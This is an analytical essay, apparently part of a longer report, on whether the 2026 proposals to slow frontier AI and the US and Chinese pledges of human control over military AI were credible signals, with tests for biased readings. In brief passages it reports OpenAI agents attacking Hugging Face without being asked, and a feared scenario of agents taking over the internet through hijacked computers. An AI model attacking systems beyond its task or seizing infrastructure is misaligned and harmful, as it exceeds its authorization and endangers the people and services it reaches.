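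China would show most convincingly that it takes safety seriously by holding back a leading model because tests had shown it to be dangerous. Chinese developers compete abroad largely by offering capable models cheaply and letting anyone download them, after which nobody can recall them. If the government stopped such a release while American companies were still ahead, China would lose customers and influence that it would want if its safety talk were a cover for catching up. Observers would still have to rule out other reasons for the delay, such as a chip shortage or a wish to keep a valuable model secret. Published test results or access for foreign evaluators would help them do so.

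## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI, as read in Beijing, Washington and rival companies

In 2026 people at the leading American AI companies proposed ways to slow the whole industry, going further than the training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic had each ordered for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest proposal, and he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. A Chinese state newspaper saw his plan as an attempt to contain China, while some Americans thought it would help China win.

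### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. The signatories, who included Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "automated AI development" means using AI systems to build better ones.

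Journalists disagreed about how much the letter asked for. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a call to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as asking only for help in building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company with no intention of slowing down could have said the same, because preparing to slow down does not commit a company to doing so.

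Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a reason for involving the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. If AI companies are in this position, they need someone else to enforce an agreement.

### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a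 persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wanted companies to take longer to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He had seen little use for the pause others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

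He set out three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
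3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they complied.

The second step would need government help, since competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. For the third, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

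*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the democracies to slow down by no more than the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if American companies slowed by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he thought would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against the theft and distillation of models.

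### Beijing, Washington and the companies

The Global Times, a state-run Chinese tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial on 13 September. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes the editorial's claim that Amodei wanted to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. But the Global Times also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that the danger Amodei described was real.

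Some accounts confuse the official responses. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, used the word "fearmongering" when asked about the essay at a press conference on 14 September, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said that all parties should work together on AI. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, but it was responding to separate American charges about distillation. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi, but it came from the Global Times. The mistake makes Beijing's official response look more hostile than it was, because a tabloid editorial commits the Chinese government to much less than a statement by Xi would.

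President Trump dismissed the proposal within two days. He said that the United States was leading China, that "whoever wins AI wins", and that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, he called the whole thing a conspiracy. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered this question by citing the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

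Rival companies responded more warmly. By the evening of 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That is much weaker than what Amodei proposed, because a company can still use a model it withholds to build the next one. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

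Other Americans suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that nobody should rely on a company to restrain itself against its own interests.

### Why one essay supported opposite readings

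Slowing down would disadvantage Amodei's company, Anthropic, while the chip controls would disadvantage China and might help Anthropic. An author who cared only about staying ahead might therefore have offered to slow down in order to get the chip controls.

Suppose that slowing down sets the author back 3, that restricting the rival is worth 4 to the author, and that a sincere author values the added safety at 5. An author who cares nothing for safety would gain 1 from the combined proposal and a sincere author would gain 6, so both would make it. If the proposal were only to slow down, the first author would lose 3 and the sincere one would still gain 2. Only the sincere author would make that proposal, so it would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

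However, a sincere author might still insist on the restriction. The value of 5 holds only if the rival does not use the time to overtake. If the author expects a careless rival to overtake, the safety gained from slowing down alone might be worth only 1, and the proposal would be worth −2 even to a sincere author. Amodei evidently expected something like this, since he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. His refusal to offer unilateral restraint is therefore not good evidence that his concern about safety was insincere.

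In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown that stayed within that lead could last a year at most, the bottom of the range he wanted, and would leave the two countries level at the end. A longer slowdown would require China to join or the United States to widen its lead. From Beijing, an effort to widen the lead is hard to tell apart from a plan to keep China behind for good.

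Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That reassurance was probably meant for Washington, but it weakened the essay as a signal, because rivals are impressed by a sacrifice only if they believe it is one. It also failed to reassure Washington. Trump objected to the slowdown and the Global Times objected to the restrictions, so each responded mainly to the part that would disadvantage its own country.

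Amodei had supported chip controls before his 2026 proposal, and they were not a new idea added to make the plan acceptable. His earlier essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek defended them without proposing a slowdown. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. That September, Anthropic had also stopped serving businesses majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. The Global Times was therefore right that Amodei wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but he had long said so openly and did not need to invent a safety argument as cover. His record on chips is weak evidence of whether he meant what he said about slowing down.

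### What each part would have shown alone

If Amodei had made his proposals separately, readers could have drawn clearer conclusions from some of them. The last row of the table describes an offer he did not make.

| Proposal by itself | Cost to Anthropic or the United States | Effect on the rival | Value as evidence of sincerity about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Possible leaks, embarrassing findings, less freedom to cut corners | None | Moderate, and higher if the evaluators can publish what they find |
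| Slower development at Anthropic alone | Some of its commercial lead | Other companies gain ground | High |
| Shared limits on companies in democracies | Small for Anthropic, because its competitors slow down too | American rivals lose the chance to overtake | Low |
| Chip controls on China | Almost none for Anthropic | China loses computing power | None |
| Access to some chips in return for verified Chinese limits | Some of the American lead | China gains computing power but accepts inspection | High, especially for Beijing |

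From Beijing's point of view, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, the essay didn't explain how China would cooperate on safety while the United States restricted its access to computing power. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked. Amodei did mention sharing incident data with Beijing, but according to The New Indian Express, he spent one sentence on that and three paragraphs on chips.

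Amodei's tone was another obstacle. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this as proof that he was stirring up an AI Cold War. Falcucci argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a grave danger, even if they were right. He thought the two sides could more easily agree on what they both stood to lose.

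A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute gives some support to this advice. It models a race between a leader and a laggard, according to The New Indian Express. In one situation, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, much as Amodei feared. This situation ends when the laggard raises its estimate of how much a catastrophe would harm it, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, Amodei's best hope of slowing China was to convince Beijing that the danger was real, and his demand for chip controls made him less credible on that point.

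### Why a true warning can look manipulative

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem of credibility. In the model, two competing AI companies each have an early warning system, a source of evidence about danger that the other cannot see. Each then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

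The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a delay in which a system stays as it was after conditions have changed. A company that starts a safety project may lose its position in the race, so both companies wait for a higher risk than they should before acting. If a 30 per cent risk would justify the project but both companies are waiting for 60 per cent, neither will act on a convincing warning that the risk is 45 per cent.

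The other result is that a company that discloses only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more severe, can destroy trust in everything it shares. A rival that sees only the alarming results, without knowing how many tests the company ran, learns very little. KGB headquarters had the same problem with its stations' reports of warning signs.

Even complete and honest evidence may fail to persuade a listener who suspects manipulation. In an invented example, a company thinks a danger has a 0.20 probability of being real, and would start a safety project if that rose above 0.50. Its rival then sends a warning. If the danger were real, any rival would send one with probability 0.9. If it were not, an honest rival would send one by mistake with probability 0.1, and a manipulative rival would send one with probability 0.9.

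A listener who is sure the rival is honest raises its estimate of the probability of danger to 0.69 and starts the project. One who thinks the rival is as likely to be manipulative as honest raises it only to 0.31 and does nothing, even though the same warning may be true. If the doubtful listener has its own tests that would expose 80 per cent of a manipulative rival's false warnings, a warning that passes them raises its estimate to about 0.62, which is enough for it to act. The ICML paper likewise concludes that a warning is most credible when the listener is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

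The responses to Amodei's essay partly fit this conclusion. OpenAI trains similar models and had investigated its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so Altman could judge much of the warning using his own company's experience. Chinese officials had less information for judging it. But Zuckerberg also runs a company that trains advanced models, and he was not persuaded that everyone should slow down. Altman also had an interest in agreeing, because shared limits would have restrained Anthropic while it was ahead.

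The model is also much simpler than the situation in 2026. It has two companies and no governments, investors or voters, and each company chooses only whether to act and whether to share evidence. Amodei was addressing the public, partly with evidence that METR and OpenAI had already published, and he was asking for restrictions on one of his listeners. The model's results follow from its assumptions, so they cannot show how often real companies distrust a true warning for these reasons.

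### What the supporters did next

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI had also introduced outside evaluators by mid-November, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called them only "somewhat embedded", which suggests that they had less access than Altman had promised. Amodei wrote that the White House accord, which six technology companies signed with Trump in September, advocated similar steps. The accord is voluntary, however. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) had already pointed out, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, a threat that any voluntary version lacks.

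OpenAI also published figures on how its pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had improved over time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed the figures as a way to measure pace and urged other companies to publish their own. This was useful because companies can't agree to limit something they can't measure, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued on ChinaTalk that nobody could measure the frontier. But the figures leave out the later stages of training, and outsiders would have to trust each company to report its own honestly.

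None of this noticeably slowed the release of new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships. Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale. Amodei had never asked companies to stop releasing models, so these releases broke no promise, but they gave sceptics no reason to change their minds.

Anthropic's lobbying gave them a reason to be more suspicious. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He thought Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and Amodei's later reply was better.

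On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse.

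This was the kind of evidence the September essay had lacked. The summer's pauses had followed attacks by the companies' own agents, which even a careless developer would have wanted to stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have disagreed, since *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading. They may have expected the delay to make a costly accident less likely, or expected the company's proposals for new laws to hold back its competitors.

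Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference could mean that he is sincere but fears falling behind if he waits longer than his rivals. It could also mean that he prefers a rule that binds everyone to a sacrifice of his own. He still paired the two halves of his proposal, wanting the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

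The companies' agreement in September did not end their suspicion of one another either. By early December, unnamed sources had told Axios that top AI executives were pushing back against the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei disputed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought that "top AI executives" largely signalled a talking point that often came from OpenAI.

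## Pledges of human control over military AI

Amodei hoped that democratic governments would eventually reach agreements on AI with authoritarian ones. The American and Chinese governments already both say that people must stay in control of military AI, but they mean different things by it.

| Pledge | What it asks for | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, usually after senior officials approve them |
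| China's position at the UN (since 2018) | A ban on using lethal weapons that are fully autonomous, unstoppable and indiscriminate | Developing such weapons, and using autonomous weapons that people can stop |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Testing, senior oversight and a responsible human chain of command | Autonomous weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in nuclear early warning, and in any conventional weapon |
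| Trump–Xi understanding (2026), in Bessent's account | Human involvement in military decisions, or perhaps only in major ones | Unclear, because neither government has published a text |

### The American directive

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon may already be exercising the "appropriate" judgment the directive calls for.

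The main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A large change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones are exempt, and the directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

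Outsiders cannot see how strictly the Pentagon reviews lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. A foreign government therefore knows that the review exists but cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon.

### China's narrow ban

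China set out its position on fully autonomous weapons in April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, added China to its list of supporters. When the campaign asked for details, the Chinese delegation said that it wanted to ban the use of these weapons but not their development or production. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had likewise banned only the use of biological weapons, and states that signed it kept building stockpiles.

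At the end of the meeting, China said for the first time that it wanted to negotiate a new agreement. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had rejected negotiating one. The talks require consensus, so China could call for a treaty with little risk of having to sign one.

China also proposed a definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3* lists its five features: the weapon is lethal, acts with total autonomy, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve by itself. In 2022 China used these features to separate "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones and, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, presented them as a package. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, a drone that finds and kills people without human approval would escape the ban as long as its operator could stop it. The same drone would need senior approval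 under the American directive. China's ban would add little to the laws of war, which already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and few armies would want a weapon they could not stop.

An early article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called the Chinese definition very narrow, with many exclusions. The article also pointed out that China's position paper, released only days before the delegation called for a ban, had not supported one. China's position is poor evidence of whether it was sincere. It would have been ideal for a government that wanted credit for restraint while it built autonomous weapons, but a government that sincerely feared uncontrollable weapons might also have refused to give up weapons that its rivals were keeping.

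In a November 2025 paper, China (2025) still called the CCW the most appropriate place to discuss these weapons and supported further talks. This position is easy for China to keep while the talks produce no treaty.

The Chinese army's goals for AI may be more informative. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim has a reason to cut the time people spend approving attacks, whatever China's diplomats propose in Geneva.

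### Nuclear weapons

In February 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version, released that November, left out this statement. More than fifty governments later endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

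The United States, Britain and France had separately promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision, not the information a leader would base it on. It would allow software to do the job of Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, as long as a leader still gave the order to fire. If the software passed on a false warning, that leader might have a few minutes to decide and no independent evidence that it was false.

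Neither leader would want a machine to take this decision away from him, so the promise is easy to believe. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of whether either government would give up a weapon it wanted.

American legislators have tried to go further. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require human judgment in planning attacks, without saying how much. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes another clause that would let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If Congress passed these rules, a later president could not drop them as easily as a summit pledge, so they would be better evidence of American intentions.

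### Google and Anthropic

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight", which resembles the Pentagon's wording.

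Google's decision to drop its pledge was weak evidence about the American government's intentions. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so the pledge had never prevented it from building an autonomous weapon. The decision was stronger evidence about how companies treat their commitments, because Google gave up a public one when it thought competition had become more serious. No rival government appears to have said that the decision changed its view of the United States.

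A year later, Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI and lost business. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes them as bans on using the AI in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. At the time, Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026).

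On 27 February 2026, the day before American forces began striking Iran, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it, though he gave the Pentagon six months to switch. A federal judge later temporarily blocked both measures, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026).

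On 11 March Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military". He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day become real.

Jiang's description was partly wrong. The Pentagon had refused a supplier's restrictions, but its own directive still applied, and he didn't account for the review it requires. The dispute also left the Pentagon's plans unclear. It may have rejected Anthropic's terms because it intended to build autonomous weapons with Claude, or it may have had no such plan and objected to a company controlling how it fights. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon gives some support to the second explanation. Altman said the deal included human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon was willing to put a version of the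 principle in a contract, although "responsibility" is a looser requirement than Anthropic's.

Jiang's remarks do not establish that Beijing had changed its assessment. China had been warning other countries since 2021 against seeking absolute military advantage through AI, and the dispute gave him a vivid example. No other rival government has publicly said that the dispute changed its view.

### American policy as Beijing might read it

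Better evidence for Jiang's fear came out in June. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the American military approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas now a person starts each action. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

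The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The reply and the passage can both be true, because the reply concerns current practice and the passage concerns the future. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. But the doctrine is more useful than the reply to a Chinese planner, who has to prepare for the weapons the United States may field in ten years.

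If American officers think they may have to remove people from decisions because China is getting faster, and Chinese officers think the same about the United States, each military's preparations will support the other's forecast. This can happen even if neither wants fully autonomous war.

The directive may change as well. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which gives a rival less reason to rely on the current wording.

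NSPM-11 also deals with companies like Anthropic. Modern Diplomacy reports that the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with AI suppliers that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology". Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Anthropic's restriction went further, since it would also have covered lawful mass surveillance.

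On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the armed services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. The memo came eleven days after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The memo broke no promise, since a command can buy thousands of drones and still have people choose their targets, but the command's name alone would make an American pledge of human control harder for Beijing to believe.

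### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions rests on Bessent's account in a television interview on 20 November. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him describing the scope of the understanding in three ways. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even in a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

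The Chinese account is much more general. Xinhua's summary of the meeting includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

Trump's own account was vague too. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimal limits on AI. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, 張 reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

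Beijing had published the narrower nuclear sentence in 2024, so its silence this time is evidence against a specific agreement, though it might have accepted Bessent's version in private and preferred not to publish it. Bessent was also leading the AI dialogue with China and had reason to present the trip as a success. The two leaders probably agreed that people should control AI, and Bessent may have presented that as a rule for military AI that they had not worked out.

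### Control that outsiders cannot see

Even a precise pledge would be hard to check, because human control depends on software and procedure. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, can wait for an operator or fire automatically, and it looks the same from outside in both modes. Directive 3000.09 addresses such weapons by requiring review of those with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Satellites could help count the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, but they cannot show which mode a drone is in, and a software update could change the mode of a whole fleet overnight.

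The two sides also lack an agreed definition of what they would be checking. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS would extend the term to the software that connects finding a target to striking it. On that view, a military could keep a person on every trigger and still have an autonomous weapon, if software had chosen the targets and ruled out the alternatives before anyone saw them.

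A person who approves strikes may also have little control over them. An operator who has to approve 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to question the machine's choice. Liao warned that without clear limits on what people must decide, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Two armies could then both truthfully report that a human approved every strike, even if only one gave its operators the time and information to refuse.

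Peacetime conduct is a poor guide to what either army would do in a war. Keeping people in control is a small disadvantage in peacetime but a much larger one when enemy drones arrive faster than operators can respond, or when the enemy has jammed the radio links that operators use to control their own drones.

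## How to tell whether an actor's reading is fixed

Outsiders cannot see how much control a military's operators have over an autonomous weapon. When a rival's conduct is that hard to observe, observers' judgements depend heavily on what they already believed, so their readings are worth testing too. Five tests help to separate a fixed reading from strong but honest doubt, though each can lead an analyst to mistake a justifiably cautious reading for a fixed one.

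### Swapping the author

An observer who judges a proposal by its terms should judge it much the same whoever made it. In the 1980s, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues tested this on American pedestrians. They described a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers and asked how it would affect the United States. They told some people that President Reagan had proposed the plan, others that unnamed policy analysts had, and others that Gorbachev had.

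Ninety per cent thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly when told it was Reagan's, compared with 80 per cent when told it was the analysts' and 44 per cent when told it was Gorbachev's. Relative to the analysts' figure, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's subtracted 36, so distrust of the rival had much more effect than loyalty to the president. The terms were actually Gorbachev's. According to the National Security Archive, in January 1986 he announced a three-stage plan to abolish nuclear weapons, starting with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons.

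In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) used the term "reactive devaluation" for this tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* reports that he connected it to naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

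Experiments in Israel produced the same effect. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, were suspicious even of their own government when it was dovish, and thought its plan was relatively bad for their own people.

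However, marking down a rival's proposal can be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. For example, a voter who cannot judge an arms plan might give it a 0.60 probability of being good for their country. If a rival would offer such a plan with probability 0.3 when it is good for the voter's country and 0.6 when it is bad, even an unprejudiced voter would lower the estimate to 0.43 on learning who proposed it. The swap is therefore a better test of specialists, who can work out for themselves what the terms would do.

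The test would be more precise if it varied the terms as well as the name. If people rate a generous plan from a rival no higher than a stingy one, they are ignoring the terms. The pedestrians as a group did not ignore them, since almost half of those who heard Gorbachev's name still thought the plan was at least fair. An AI company could run a similar test by having some of its staff rank rivals' safety frameworks with the names removed, and others rank them with the names left on.

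A swap also measures opinions of a proposal, which may differ from opinions of its author. Weinberger would probably have passed this test because he liked the terms of the INF Treaty, even though he did not trust Gorbachev.

Researchers can also compare how different readers interpret the same act by the same actor. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's broader beliefs.

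Opinions can also move apart when everyone weighs a signal in the same way. Suppose a hawk puts the probability that Iran is sincere at 0.05, a dove puts it at 0.50, and both assign the deal a likelihood ratio of 4. The hawk rises to 0.17 and the dove to 0.80, so the gap between them grows from 45 points to 63 although neither has dismissed the signal. To tell whether the hawk is discounting the signal, a researcher has to compare the hawk's odds before and after the deal. Here, both observers' odds quadrupled. A hawk who stayed at 0.05 would have treated the deal as no evidence.

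### Comparing reactions to friendly and hostile acts

Someone with a fixed hostile reading should react to a rival's threats but not to its concessions. Researchers look for this difference over long periods using event data, which are dated records, drawn from news reports, of what one government did to another. They score each act from hostile to friendly. On a widely used scale by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, a military attack scores −10 and a grant of military aid scores +8.3. They then add up the scores for each month and estimate how much one government's conduct depends on what the other did the month before.

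Goldstein and John Freeman applied this method to American, Soviet and Chinese relations during the Cold War in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They found that the powers often answered cooperation with cooperation, although each also tended to continue its own earlier policy. But a government can return a favour in the hope of more without trusting its rival, so event data are better evidence of policy than of belief.

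A single net score for each month can also hide the difference that matters here. If a rival makes a concession worth +5 and a threat worth −5 in the same month, the total is zero. A researcher looking for a fixed reading should estimate the two reactions separately:

*response* = *a* × (rival's friendly acts) + *b* × (rival's hostile acts) + *k* × (own conduct last month)

Hostile acts are scored as negative numbers, so *a* and *b* are both positive for a government that answers in kind. If *a* is close to 0 and *b* is 0.6, the government responds to threats but ignores concessions.

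Coded speeches are more direct evidence of what an actor believes. Holsti coded Dulles's speeches, but he also took his measure of Soviet hostility from Dulles. A better test would measure the rival's conduct with event data and the observer's opinion with speeches. Coders could also record whether the speaker attributes each act to the rival's choice or to outside pressure. If a speaker attributes 18 of 20 concessions to pressure but only 2 of 20 threats, the speaker's explanations probably depend on whether the act was welcome.

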